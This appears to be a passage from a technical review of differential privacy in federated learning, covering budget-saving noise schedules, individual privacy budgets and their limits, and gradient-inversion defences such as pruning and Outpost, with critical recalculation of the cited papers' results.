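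| Dataset | No privacy | ε = 10, even spending | ε = 10, saving | Mixed budgets, even spending | Mixed budgets, saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 72.95 | 64.80 | 67.90 | 65.45 | 70.57 |
| MNIST | 90.23 | 76.79 | 80.20 | 76.94 | 83.83 |
| Adult Income | 78.93 | 60.12 | 72.14 | 70.93 | 77.53 |

Saving privacy budget for later rounds improved accuracy in all six comparisons, by 3.1 to 12.0 percentage points. The paper reports the gains with mixed budgets as 7.8%, 8.9% and 9.3%, but these are relative to the baseline's accuracy. In percentage points, they are 5.1, 6.9 and 6.6.

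These guarantees are weak, since a client's participation can make a result up to 22,000 times as likely at ε = 10 and up to about ten trillion times as likely at ε = 30. The method also helped in tests with stricter budgets of 2, 5 and 10, where accuracy rose from 60.99% to 65.75% on FashionMNIST and from 63.35% to 66.50% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 25 to 100, accuracy rose only from 34.97% to 35.41%, compared with 44.42% without privacy.

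The largest gain, on Adult Income, is less meaningful than it seems because a model that always guessed the lower income class would be right about 76% of the time. Both private models did worse than that with ε = 10 for everyone, and saving did only slightly better than that with mixed budgets.

Kiani and colleagues also compared their method with quantile clipping, using the same ε for all clients. They ran quantile clipping once with default values for the server's learning rate and momentum, and once with the best values from a set of candidates.

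| Dataset and budget | Fixed threshold | Quantile clipping, default | Quantile clipping, tuned | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, ε = 10 | 64.80 | 60.23 | 67.64 | 67.90 |
| FashionMNIST, ε = 5 | 51.06 | 52.39 | 52.39 | 60.79 |
| MNIST, ε = 10 | 76.79 | 65.59 | 78.04 | 80.20 |
| MNIST, ε = 5 | 61.45 | 55.48 | 55.48 | 69.07 |

At ε = 10, the method led tuned quantile clipping by only 0.3 points on FashionMNIST and 2.2 on MNIST. At ε = 5 it led by 8.4 and 13.6 points, but there quantile clipping's tuned results were the same as its default ones. On MNIST at ε = 5, quantile clipping also lost to the fixed threshold by 6 points, which suggests that some other setting suited it badly. Mehmood and colleagues blamed similar failures on the starting threshold. The two methods could be combined, since one adapts C and the other adapts how the budget is spent, but nobody has worked out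 the privacy accounting for this.

### The number of rounds matters more

The strongest reason for caution comes from the paper's own tests with longer training. These used budgets of 10, 20 and 30 on both image datasets:

| Dataset | Rounds | Even spending | Saving | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 25 | 62.57 | 66.55 | 72.95 |
| FashionMNIST | 50 | 71.80 | 75.51 | 76.00 |
| FashionMNIST | 100 | 71.29 | 75.63 | 80.14 |
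| MNIST | 25 | 64.53 | 74.69 | 90.23 |
| MNIST | 50 | 89.57 | 90.78 | 93.42 |
| MNIST | 100 | 87.00 | 90.15 | 95.91 |

With the same total privacy budget, training for 50 rounds instead of 25 raised the accuracy of spending the budget evenly by 9 points on FashionMNIST and 25 points on MNIST. Spending evenly over 50 rounds was also more accurate than saving budget over 25 rounds on both datasets. At 50 rounds, saving still led by 3.7 points on FashionMNIST, but its lead on MNIST fell from 10.2 points to 1.2. Most of its advantage on MNIST at 25 rounds therefore came from training the baseline for too few rounds.

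The baselines also vary between experiments. On FashionMNIST, spending the budget evenly gave 65.45% accuracy in the main comparison and 62.57% in the later ones, with the same budgets and rounds. On MNIST, it gave 76.94% with budgets of 10, 15 and 20, but only 64.53% with the looser budgets of 10, 20 and 30. Looser budgets need less noise, so they should not lower accuracy by 12 points. Either the settings differed in some other way or the results vary widely between runs, and the paper does not report the variation between runs.

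Some figures may also be copying errors. In an MNIST test that varies the number of clients, the results for 75 clients (70.93% and 77.53%) are identical to those for Adult Income in the main comparison.

The saving rates need tuning too. With rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the three groups, the method scored 77.39% on MNIST and 66.55% on FashionMNIST. With rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, it scored 72.72% and 70.57%. The first set was better on MNIST but worse on FashionMNIST, and the differences are about as large as the gain from saving. Moving the switch round between 7 and 19 changed accuracy by 2.2 to 2.5 points, and the published ε doesn't include the privacy loss from choosing that round.

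The most serious problem is that the reported accuracy seems too high for the amount of noise required. The average clipping threshold was 250, and z has to be about 2.5 for ε = 10 over 25 rounds. With 90 clients, the noise on each weight of the average would then have a standard deviation of about 7 in every round. Weights in a small image network are usually well below 1, so a model with this much noise could hardly reach 65% accuracy. The software probably added less noise than the formulas require, in which case the stated ε does not hold for any of the private models, whether or not they save budget.

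### The best schedule as a control problem

Biccari and Song asked which noise schedule is best when the total ρ is fixed. They treated this as a control problem, choosing a sequence of noise levels to steer the model during training. The goal is a final model that is, on average, as close as possible to the one the same training would produce without noise. Closeness is measured by the squared distance between weights, which is only a proxy for accuracy.

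Every optimal schedule provably spends the entire budget. No later step can correct the noise added in the last step, so using any leftover budget to reduce that noise always helps.

If training responds to noise in a linear way, the best schedule has a simple form. Let $\rho_t$ be the charge of step t. The expected squared distance is then

$$\sum_t \frac{a_t}{\rho_t}$$

where $a_t$ measures how strongly noise from step t affects the final model. It grows with the square of the learning rate, because the learning rate multiplies the noise, and it depends on whether later steps shrink or magnify the disturbance. At the best schedule, moving a little budget from one step to another makes no difference, so $a_t/\rho_t^2$ is the same for every step. The charge $\rho_t$ is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{a_t}$. This is the same square-root rule that Hong and colleagues found by minimising their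 bound.

Suppose noise from the first half of training reaches the final model at half its original strength, while noise from the second half arrives at full strength. Variance goes with the square of strength, so $a_t$ is ¼ in the first half and 1 in the second. The square-root rule gives each late round twice the charge of an early one. With 100 rounds and a total ρ of 0.5, the plans compare as follows:

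| Plan | z, rounds 1–50 | z, rounds 51–100 | Final noise variance (even spending = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spending | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Square-root rule | 12.2 | 8.7 | 90 |

The best possible schedule lowers the variance of the final noise by 10% and its standard deviation by 5%, compared with splitting the privacy budget evenly across rounds. An even split would achieve the same noise with a total ρ of 0.556, which raises the bound on ε from 5.3 to 5.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The gain is small for a schedule that someone has to derive or tune.

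The gain is larger when later training erases more of the early noise:

| Strength at which early noise reaches the final model | Best share of the budget for the first half | Final noise variance (even spending = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 100 |
| 50% | 33% | 90 |
| 25% | 20% | 74 |
| 10% | 9% | 60 |

Even if later training erased the early noise completely, the variance would only halve. Saving too much can also increase the variance. Suppose all of Kiani and colleagues' clients saved at a rate of 0.5, which leaves 18% of the budget for the first 12 of 25 rounds. Compared with even spending, this plan lowers the final variance by 25% if early noise reaches the final model at a quarter of its strength, but raises it by 2% if the noise arrives at half its strength. Clients cannot tell in advance which case applies without a model of how training behaves.

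### When the learning rate is enough

Real networks don't respond to noise linearly, so Biccari and Song also developed an algorithm for the general case. It simulates noisy training many times on public data and traces each run backwards to measure how far the noise at each step moved the final model. It then shifts budget towards the steps where less noise would help most, keeping the total fixed. They tested it on ordinary central training with record-level privacy and total ρ between 0.25 and 1.

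With a constant learning rate, the optimised schedule lowered the squared distance from the noiseless model by 1.0% to 1.8% on a synthetic tabular dataset, compared with spending the privacy budget evenly across rounds. The difference was below 0.02% for a FashionMNIST network trained from scratch.

In a third task, the learning rate jumped partway through training. The optimised schedule used much more of the privacy budget after the jump and lowered the squared distance by 27.45%. A simpler rule, which sets each step's share of the budget in proportion to its learning rate, lowered it by 27.47%. At ρ = 0.25, the optimised schedule raised test accuracy from 68.61% to 69.43%, closing about a third of the gap to training without noise. The simpler rule did nearly as well on accuracy and needs no simulation or public data.

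This rule does not apply directly to federated averaging. A client adds noise to its finished update, so the server's learning rate scales the noise but the learning rate of the client's local steps does not. Kiani and colleagues' server always adds the average update at full size, so under the rule, their system would spend its privacy budget evenly across rounds. Any benefit from saving budget in their system has to come from later rounds erasing early noise.

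In the last task, the algorithm trained only the final part of a network whose other layers were pretrained on public data. The learning rate was constant, so the simple rule again spent the budget evenly. The optimised schedule lowered the squared distance by 7.7% at ρ = 0.5 and 4.3% at ρ = 0.25, and it did better in all ten repetitions at each budget. It also beat an exponential schedule with one tuned setting, by 3.3% and 2.2%. Biccari and Song closely examined two schedules, chosen because they had the largest gains over the linear approximation, and both spent more privacy budget early in training than late.

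## Individual budgets: matching protection to the sensitivity of each person's data

Kiani and colleagues gave their clients different privacy budgets and assumed these were already set. In practice, someone has to choose the budgets, and several training methods can then use the differences between them. Critics have since asked whether the budgets reveal private information about people, and whether a system could perform about as well if it left out the few people who want the most protection.

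### Who decides, and how a label becomes a number

Lawmakers, the institution that holds the data and the person the data describes can all help decide how sensitive it is. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to data about health, genetics, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sex life, among others, but it doesn't rank these categories or set values of ε. A hospital can make finer distinctions, for example by treating psychiatric notes as more sensitive than X-rays of broken wrists, but it still has to choose the values of ε itself.

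People also differ in how much privacy protection they want. In *Have it your way*, Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023) cite surveys that divide the public into at least three groups, who want strong, average or weak protection. They suggest that people choose between levels such as high, medium and low, and that an ethics committee set the ε for each level. This guards against the organisation that trains the model nudging people towards weak protection, and against people accepting weak protection because they misjudge the risk. Boenisch and colleagues also recommend explaining the risk as percentages or frequencies, as doctors do.

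The conversion to percentages is simple. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a person's record is or isn't in the training data. Leaving δ aside, the attacker's confidence after seeing the model can rise to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. For the budgets that Boenisch and colleagues used in most experiments, this gives:

| Protection | ε | A result can become at most this much more likely | Attacker's confidence, starting from 50% |
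|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| Medium | 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| Weak | 3 | 20 times | 95% |

A committee could discuss the last column without knowing what ε is. It could also see that ε = 10, the strictest budget in Kiani and colleagues' main tests, would let the same attacker become 99.995% certain.

Individual differential privacy, also called heterogeneous or personalized, gives each person $i$ a separate limit $\varepsilon_i$. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in that person's data,

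$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon_i}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Ordinary differential privacy uses the same $\varepsilon_i$ for everyone. That shared value has to be the strictest anyone asks for, so one cautious person can determine the noise for everybody.

### Sampling protected records less often, or clipping them harder

Boenisch and colleagues adapted the standard algorithm for private training on central data and proposed two ways to fit several budgets into one run.

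The sampling method uses one noise multiplier z for everyone but draws records with strict budgets less often. Privacy loss grows roughly with the square of the sampling rate, so a 10% cut in the rate lowers the loss by about 19%. Before training, a search finds the value of z and the sampling rates that make each group of records with the same budget use up that budget at the last step, while keeping the average batch size unchanged.

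The clipping method samples all records equally often but gives those with strict budgets a lower clipping threshold, so that one level of noise on the sum suits every budget. Kiani and colleagues later used lower thresholds in the same way for clients with strict budgets.

On CIFAR-10, the two methods arrived at these settings for a population in which 34% wanted strong protection, 43% medium and 23% weak:

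| Group | ε | Sampling rate, sampling method | Threshold, clipping method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong protection | 1 | 1.2% | 0.24 |
| Medium | 2 | 2.2% | 0.43 |
| Weak | 3 | 3.1% | 0.57 |
| Everyone, ordinary training | 1 | 2.0% | 0.40 |

Ordinary training with ε = 1 needs noise with a standard deviation of 1.32 on the sum. Either method reduces this by about 40%, to about 0.8. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over ten runs.

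| Dataset | ε = 1 for everyone | Sampling method | Clipping method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.75 | 97.81 | 97.78 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 83.26 | 85.89 | 85.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.77 | 57.86 | 58.03 |

Results varied by well under a point between runs, so the gains are real. The two methods did equally well. Some of the gain came from retuning. On CIFAR-10, the individual versions did best with 60 or 70 passes over the data, compared with 30 for ordinary training. With the settings of ordinary training, they gained 2.1 points instead of 5. Fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, with budgets of 5, 7.5 and 10 gained 0.2 to 0.6 points compared with giving everyone ε = 5.

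Boenisch and colleagues found no datasets that record people's privacy preferences, so they assigned the budgets at random. With random budgets, even the people with the strictest setting benefited. On MNIST, the model trained with the sampling method classified their training records correctly 97.4% of the time, compared with 96.6% when everyone had ε = 1, because it had learned more from everyone else's data.

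The result reversed when the records with strict budgets were all of one kind. In a test on CIFAR-10, one class had ε = 1 and the rest had ε = 2. Accuracy on that class fell from 55% to 26% in one case and from 33% to 7% in another, while accuracy on the other classes rose by about two points. A model could similarly lose accuracy on an illness whose patients mostly ask for strong protection.

The stronger guarantees also gave better protection in practice. In a membership inference test, the attack ranked a training record above an outside record 53.7% of the time for people with a budget of ε = 10 and 58.1% of the time for people with ε = 20. Random guessing would give 50%.

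### Federated versions

In federated learning, individual budgets are easy to apply to records when each client adds its own noise, since each client can choose its own z. Protecting whole clients is harder, because the noise has to suit a sum of many clients' contributions. *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Xu, Hu and Kotevska, 2025) addresses this case and also treats the server as curious.

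The basic system, GDPFed, sorts clients into groups by privacy budget. In each round, the selected clients in each group clip their updates, add their shares of the noise and send the results through secure aggregation. The server receives one sum per group, with enough noise to meet the strictest budget in that group, and adds the sums with different weights.

In an improved version, GDPFed+, the server keeps only the largest entries of each group's sum, retaining 70% for the group with the strictest budget, 80% for the middle one and 90% for the loosest. This causes no further privacy loss because the noise has already been added. The server also chooses, before training, how often to select clients from each group. It does this by minimising an upper bound on the training error that depends on each group's size and noise, while keeping the number of clients per round fixed. On FashionMNIST,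 with 6,000 clients in three equal groups and 120 clients per round, the optimised split takes about 14 clients from the strictest group, 38 from the middle and 68 from the loosest, instead of 40 from each.

The three groups' privacy budgets were ε = 0.5, 1.5 and 3, except on CIFAR-10, where they were 2, 6 and 12. The column for individual clipping and sampling gives results for a federated adaptation of Boenisch and colleagues' work. Accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs.

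| Task | No privacy | Strictest ε for all | GDPFed | Individual clipping and sampling | GDPFed+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 78.96 | 71.88 | 73.97 | 74.80 | 75.83 |
| SVHN | 84.13 | 40.80 | 59.11 | 66.46 | 71.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.40 | 32.10 | 34.00 | 37.49 | 38.78 |
| Shakespeare | 60.62 | 34.97 | 37.63 | 37.26 | 42.00 |

GDPFed+ came first on every task. Nearly all of its lead over GDPFed came from the sampling rates, since discarding small entries added only 0.4 points on average.

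It is less clear that individual budgets explain the lead over the strictest-for-all baseline. Xu and colleagues report that grouping nearly halves the noise on FashionMNIST, but their figure averages the noise variances of the three groups. Those variances add up when the server combines the groups' sums. Calculated from the published noise multipliers, the noise on each weight of the average update has a standard deviation of 0.019 with the strictest budget for all, 0.024 with grouping alone (GDPFed) and 0.0165 with optimised sampling rates as well. Compared with the baseline, grouping alone increased the noise relative to the signal, and the full method reduced it by about 12%.

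GDPFed still beat the baseline, possibly because of its weights. With groups of equal size, the printed weights add up to one third, so the model moves only a third as far as the average update would move it. This works like a lower server learning rate, which helps when noise is heavy. The baseline may also have had a poor clipping threshold, C. On SVHN, raising C by half lowered the baseline's accuracy from 40.8% to 26.1%, and the paper reports no test of a smaller C. With a tuned threshold and learning rate, the baseline might have come much closer to GDPFed's accuracy.

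*PAC-DP*, by Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), protects individual records, with each client adding its own noise. It is designed to give each client a clipping threshold that suits its budget. A client with a large ε needs little noise, so it can use a high threshold, while a client with a small ε does better with a low one.

The server works out the relationship before training:

1. It takes a public or synthetic dataset that resembles the clients' data.
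2. It simulates private training for every combination of several budgets and several thresholds, and notes the most accurate threshold for each budget.
3. It removes outliers and fits a quadratic curve, $F(\varepsilon) = \alpha\varepsilon^2 + \beta\varepsilon + \gamma$, through these best thresholds.

In round $t$, client $i$ uses the threshold $F(\varepsilon_i)\cdot\lambda(t)$. The factor $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first 60% of the rounds and then falls along a cosine curve to 0.1. In a run of 100 rounds, the threshold in round 80 would be 55% of its starting value. The thresholds don't depend on private data, so choosing them uses none of the privacy budget.

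Zhou and colleagues report accuracy up to 26% higher and convergence up to 45.5% faster than with fixed thresholds at the same budget. The method depends heavily on the public data. The paper's theorem bounds the loss from an imperfect curve, but it covers only error from simulation noise and the choice of a quadratic, not any mismatch between the public data and the clients' data. Such a mismatch could seriously degrade the results, since typical update lengths differed by a factor of about 600 across the six tasks that Andrew and colleagues measured.

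The privacy accounting contains the same error as FedDimDP's. Zhou and colleagues assume that replacing one record changes the average gradient by at most C/B, where B is the batch size, but the true limit is 2C/B. The true ρ is therefore four times the stated value, so a reported ε of 2.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ would be about 4.7. The comparison with fixed thresholds remains fair if those runs used the same accounting.

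### When the budget depends on the data

A person's choice of privacy budget can hint at a diagnosis. A stricter definition of privacy would therefore hide the budget along with the data, so that nobody could tell a sick person with a strict budget from a healthy person with a loose one. Differential privacy can meet this definition, but it can then make almost no use of the looser budgets.

Cyffers and Ziani (2026), in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, give a short proof of this, which the field had known informally and credits to Kobbi Nissim, Salil Vadhan and David Xiao. Let ε\* and δ\* be the strictest values in the dataset. Suppose that whenever one person's data and budget both change, the stricter of the two budgets has to hold. Take any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person, and build a third, $D''$, in which that person has the strictest budget.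 Then $D$ and $D''$ are neighbours, and so are $D''$ and $D'$. The strictest budget applies to both pairs:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon^*}\Pr[M(D'')\in S] + \delta^*$$

$$\Pr[M(D'')\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon^*}\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta^*$$

Inserting the second line into the first gives

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{2\varepsilon^*}\Pr[M(D')\in S] + (1+e^{\varepsilon^*})\,\delta^*$$

Everyone therefore has a guarantee of at most 2ε\*, whatever budget they chose. If one patient in a clinic chooses ε = 0.1 and all the others choose 3, the clinic has to train as if nobody had accepted more than 0.2. The argument doesn't depend on how the mechanism works, so it holds for every kind of training.

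Systems with individual budgets avoid this result by offering a weaker guarantee, which treats the list of budgets as fixed and protects only the data. Boenisch and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if the budgets stay confidential, since the party that trains the model holds the raw data anyway. An outsider would find it hard to work out the budgets from the model. Existing methods for estimating a model's privacy need between 1,000 and 100,000 additional models, and even then, the risks of the two groups in Boenisch and colleagues' own test overlapped too much to reliably tell which group any one person belonged to.

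This argument works for central training with a trusted party, but not for GDPFed, where the server is one of the suspected attackers and itself sorts the clients by budget. A model's accuracy can also hint at a group's confidential budgets. Anyone with some test pictures could have noticed that a model recognised one class 7% of the time and guessed that the budgets were the reason.

An older scheme by Alaggan and colleagues, which Boenisch and colleagues describe, gives people who want strong protection a random budget from a range that overlaps with the budgets of less concerned people. A person's budget then no longer proves how much protection they asked for, but a cautious person sometimes gets the weakest protection on offer.

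Basing labels on the type of data avoids the problem more cleanly. If a clinic gives every HIV test result the same strict budget, negative and positive results get the same protection, and the budget reveals only that the person took a test. Legal categories work this way, since information about a person's health counts as health data whether or not the person is ill. The approach works only if the label does not depend on the value it protects and belonging to the category is not itself sensitive.

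When people choose their own privacy budgets, their choices may correlate with their data, and theory has only begun to address this case. Cyffers and Ziani describe Chaudhuri and Courtade's *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (2025) as the first breakthrough in over a decade on individual budgets that correlate with the data. Cyffers and Ziani's own results, like most in the field, assume no such correlation.

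### Leaving out the strictest people

Papers on individual budgets usually compare their method with applying the strictest budget to everyone. Cyffers and Ziani argue that this baseline is too easy to beat, because a sensible operator with one very cautious participant would leave that person out and use a single looser budget for the rest.

They test the idea on the simplest task, estimating the average of numbers between −½ and ½. With $n$ people at a common ε, using Laplace noise (a bell-like distribution with a sharper peak than the normal one), the expected squared error in the worst case is

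$$\frac{1}{4n} + \frac{2}{(n\varepsilon)^2}$$

The first part comes from having a limited sample and the second from the noise. Now take 1,000 people, one of whom wants ε = 0.01 while the other 999 accept ε = 1. There are three ways to proceed:

| Method | Error from the sample | Error from the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 for everyone | 0.00025 | 0.02 | 0.02025 |
| Drop the cautious person, ε = 1 for the rest | 0.00025 | 0.000002 | 0.000252 |
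| Keep everyone, give the cautious person 1/100 of the weight | 0.00025 | 0.000002 | 0.000252 |

Dropping one person cuts the error about 80-fold. The third method, the best weighted average, gives people with strict budgets less influence on the result, but improves on dropping that person by only about 0.002%. Comparing it only with the first row would therefore attribute to individual budgets a gain that comes almost all from ignoring one person.

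The benefit of weighting depends on the mix of budgets. If some data are public and the rest share one private budget, dropping the less accurate source is at most twice as bad as using the best weighted average. This is because combining a private estimate with error $a$ and a public estimate with error $b$ gives an error of $ab/(a+b)$, which is never less than half of the smaller error. The ratio approaches two only when the two errors are similar. With 10,000 private records at ε = 0.001 and 12 public ones, dropping is 1.95 times as bad. With more or fewer public records, the advantage of weighting soon disappears.

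With two private budgets, dropping is at most four times as bad. A factor of four isn't negligible, since doubling every ε reduces the error by the same factor when noise dominates it.

With many different budgets, no constant limits how much a weighted average can improve on a common ε. Suppose one person accepts ε = 1, two accept ½, four accept ¼, and so on through ten levels, up to 512 people at 1/512. If the operator drops everyone below some cutoff and gives the rest a common ε, the number of people left times that ε is always below 2, so the noise stays large and the squared error is about 0.50. The weighted average uses all ten levels and cuts the error to 0.025, a factor of 20. Cyffers and Ziani prove that the gap can grow with the square of the number of levels, up to roughly the square of the logarithm of the number of people. Their example is extreme, though. Even the better estimate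 is poor for a group this size, because a squared error of 0.025 means a typical miss of 0.16 on a scale one unit wide.

Dropping people also gives everyone who remains the same guarantee, which is easier to explain and audit. Those who would have accepted a looser budget get more protection than they asked for.

Cyffers and Ziani leave open how far their results extend to training a model, which is more complicated than taking an average. Boenisch and colleagues tested leaving out the strictest group on MNIST. When 34% of people wanted ε = 1, training on the rest with ε = 2 reached 97.6% accuracy, compared with 96.75% for training on everyone at ε = 1 and 97.81% for the sampling method. Dropping the strictest group therefore captured four fifths of the sampling method's gain. When 54% wanted ε = 1, dropping them removed more than half the data and captured only two fifths of the gain (97.1%,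 against 97.6% for the sampling method).

Xu and colleagues did not test this baseline, but their figures suggest that it would have been strong. If the server took 40 clients per round from each of the two looser groups on FashionMNIST, at ε = 1.5, the noise on each weight of the average would be 0.018, below the 0.019 that results from applying the strictest budget to everyone. Drawing all 120 clients per round from those two groups would, by a rough estimate, bring the noise below the 0.0165 reached with optimised sampling rates. All clients in this test drew their data from the same distribution, so excluding a third of them would have done the model little harm.

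The best argument for individual budgets is that real clients are rarely interchangeable. The analysis of averages assumes that people's budgets are unrelated to their data, so those who remain after others are left out still represent everyone. If the patients who choose strong protection are mostly those with one disease, leaving them out removes that disease from the model. Individual budgets keep some information about the disease, although the tests with one protected class suggest it may be very little.

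### When one person's risk depends on other people's choices

Individual budgets are meant to give people control over their own risk. Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Privacy Depends on Others* that the sampling method gives them only partial control.

An (ε, δ) pair is one point on a training run's privacy curve, which also includes pairs with a smaller ε and a larger δ. Two runs can share one point but differ everywhere else. In the sampling method, everyone has the same noise multiplier and the average batch size is fixed, so each person's sampling rate depends on everyone's budgets. If other people's budgets change, a person's guarantee still holds at the agreed (ε, δ), but the rest of their curve shifts, which changes their actual exposure to membership inference.

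Kaiser and colleagues measure exposure as the largest gap between an attack's true positive rate and its false positive rate. For people with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻¹², the theoretical maximum exposure ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending only on the privacy budgets everyone else had chosen. Measurements on trained models showed a significant effect in nine of ten settings.

Other participants, or the organisation that runs the training, could exploit this to expose a particular person without breaking anyone's formal guarantee. In a test on records of credit-card customers, such manipulation succeeded against 62% of 1,000 targeted records. The remaining records showed no change, which Kaiser and colleagues attribute to differences in how strongly a model memorises individual records. The test used one dataset and a very small δ, which they chose partly because it makes the effect easier to measure.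 In their calculations, the maximum exposure varied by 0.07 at δ = 10⁻³ and by 0.16 at δ = 10⁻¹².

In theory, switching to the clipping method removes the problem, because a person's curve then depends only on the noise relative to that person's own threshold, which the budget fixes. In experiments, an effect about a tenth as large remained, probably because the model trains differently when other people's thresholds change. Since the two methods were equally accurate in Boenisch and colleagues' tests, clipping looks like the safer default.

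For operators who prefer sampling, Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number to the guarantee. Let $f(\alpha)$ be the lowest rate of missed detections that an attack can achieve when its false-alarm rate is α, in an ordinary run where everyone has the person's budget. Let $\tilde f$ be the same curve for the run with individual budgets. The distance between the runs is the smallest κ for which

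$$f(\alpha+\kappa) - \kappa \;\le\; \tilde f(\alpha) \quad\text{for every } \alpha,$$

taken in both directions, with the larger value counting. The person's contract then states ε, δ and a maximum distance $\bar\Delta$. With $\bar\Delta = 0.05$, the definition implies that other people's choices can raise the gap between correct detections and false alarms by at most 0.10 over the ordinary run. An operator whose settings exceed the limit has to change the mix, for example by adding public data with a suitable budget, or use the clipping method.

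The same concern applies to GDPFed+, because its optimiser sets each group's sampling rate from the budgets of all the groups. When the strictest group's ε rises, for instance, the server selects clients from the other two groups less often and adjusts their noise to match. Kaiser and colleagues did not test GDPFed+. In PAC-DP, a client's threshold and noise depend on its own budget, public data and the number of rounds it joins, so other clients' budgets do not affect its protection.

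## Outpost: pruning and noise matched to estimated leakage risk

Systems with individual budgets still aim for a limit ε that holds against any attack. Other defences give up this guarantee and try to stop only gradient inversion, with less loss of accuracy. Most use pruning masks. Outpost combines a mask with noise, which it varies according to an estimate of how much each gradient leaks.

### Fixed masks

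Zhu and colleagues proposed the simplest mask when they published their attack. The client sets the smallest entries of its gradient to zero and keeps the largest, which matter most for training. In their tests, zeroing more than 70% of the entries made the recovered images unrecognisable.

Soteria (2021) masks the gradient of a single layer. Many image networks turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, then pass these through a fully connected layer, whose gradient can reveal them. Soteria estimates how much each feature would help an attacker rebuild the picture and sets the gradient entries for the most revealing features to zero. It leaves the gradients of all other layers unchanged to preserve accuracy.

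Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, tested pruning against the stronger attack of Geiping and colleagues. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked gradients from small batches. They also gave the attacker the image labels and the statistics used to normalise each batch, which a real server often lacks. They measured protection with LPIPS, which scores how different two images look, so a higher score means better protection.

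They also tested InstaHide, which replaces each training picture with a blend of several pictures and flips the signs of random pixel values.

| Defence | Test accuracy (%) | LPIPS, batch of 1 | LPIPS, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.37 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Pruning 70% | 93.01 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Pruning 90% | 90.57 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Pruning 99% | 88.61 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Pruning 99.9% | 83.58 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
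| InstaHide, blending 4 pictures | 90.04 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| InstaHide and pruning 90% | 86.10 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Pruning 70% of the entries hardly changed the recovered images, which were still recognisable at 90%. Huang and colleagues estimate that pruning alone would have to remove at least 99.9% of the entries to protect the images, which lowers accuracy by about 10 points. InstaHide alone gave better accuracy and protection than pruning at that level, though an attacker could still make out vague shapes in a batch of 32. Combining InstaHide with 90% pruning made the images almost unrecognisable, with accuracy about 7 points lower than with no defence.

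Pruning has to go so far partly because the gradient has many more values than the picture. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. Pruning 90% of the gradient still leaves more than a million exact values that depend on the picture, and pruning 99.9% leaves about 11,000. Larger batches help because an attacker then has to recover many pictures from the same number of values. Huang and colleagues consider batches of fewer than 32 images unsafe even with some weak defences in place.

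The study did not include training with differential privacy (DP) because most implementations for images fine-tune a pretrained model, which makes a fair comparison difficult. It therefore ranks masks against each other but cannot show whether a mask is better than well-chosen noise.

### How Outpost decides where to add noise

Wang, Hugh and Li, in *More Than Enough Is Too Much* (2024), noticed that the code for several published attacks replaced the network's starting weights with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, a much wider range than training software normally uses. The attack of Zhu and colleagues recovered much noisier images when the network had standard starting weights, and hardly recognisable ones when it was pretrained. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that a layer leaks more when its weights are more spread out. They also found that an update leaks less after more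 local steps.

Outpost uses both observations. In local training step $i$ of a round, the client does the following:

1. It decides at random whether to alter the gradient. It always does so in the first step, and later with probability $1/(1+0.1i)$, which is one half at step 10 and one fifth at step 40.
2. If it alters the gradient, it computes the variance $r$ of the weights in each layer and treats this as the layer's leakage risk.
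3. It sets the smallest 80% of the gradient entries in each layer to zero.
4. It ranks the entries by Fisher information, an estimate of how much each weight matters to the model's predictions, and adds normal noise with standard deviation $0.8r$ to the top 40%.
5. It takes the training step with the altered gradient.

Wang and colleagues add noise to important entries because the large ones that survive pruning contain most of the information an attacker needs. They estimate each entry's Fisher information by squaring its value in the batch's average gradient. This ranks the entries in the same order as their size, so the noise should fall on the 20% that survived pruning and on another 20% that the client has just set to zero. The remaining 60% stay zero.

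The noise varies much more between networks than between steps. Standard software draws the starting weights of a layer with 300 inputs between −0.058 and 0.058. Their variance is 0.0011, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0009. With weights drawn between −0.5 and 0.5, the variance is 0.083 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.067, 75 times as large.

### The accuracy results

Wang and colleagues divided EMNIST and CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients. In each round, 10 clients trained a small network for five passes over their data in batches of 32. Each CIFAR-10 client had 500 images, so it took about 78 steps per round, and Outpost would alter about 21 of them on average.

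Outpost reduced accuracy by 3.28% on EMNIST and 2.19% on CIFAR-10 compared with training without a defence, and slowed training by 3.54% and 1.47%. A baseline that added noise to every gradient reached only 91.5% and 83.1% of the undefended accuracy. Soteria and GradDefense, which adds noise according to how sensitive each layer is to the input, made training about ten times slower because they need extra calculations in every local step.

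The noise baseline is weaker evidence than it looks because Wang and colleagues set the noise level by hand. They label the baseline differential privacy but report no ε and no search for a better level. Its noise had a standard deviation of 0.32 (a variance of 0.1), about 350 times that of the noise Outpost would add to the 300-input layer at its standard starting weights. Much weaker noise would have reduced accuracy less, but the experiment does not show whether it would have protected the images as well as Outpost.

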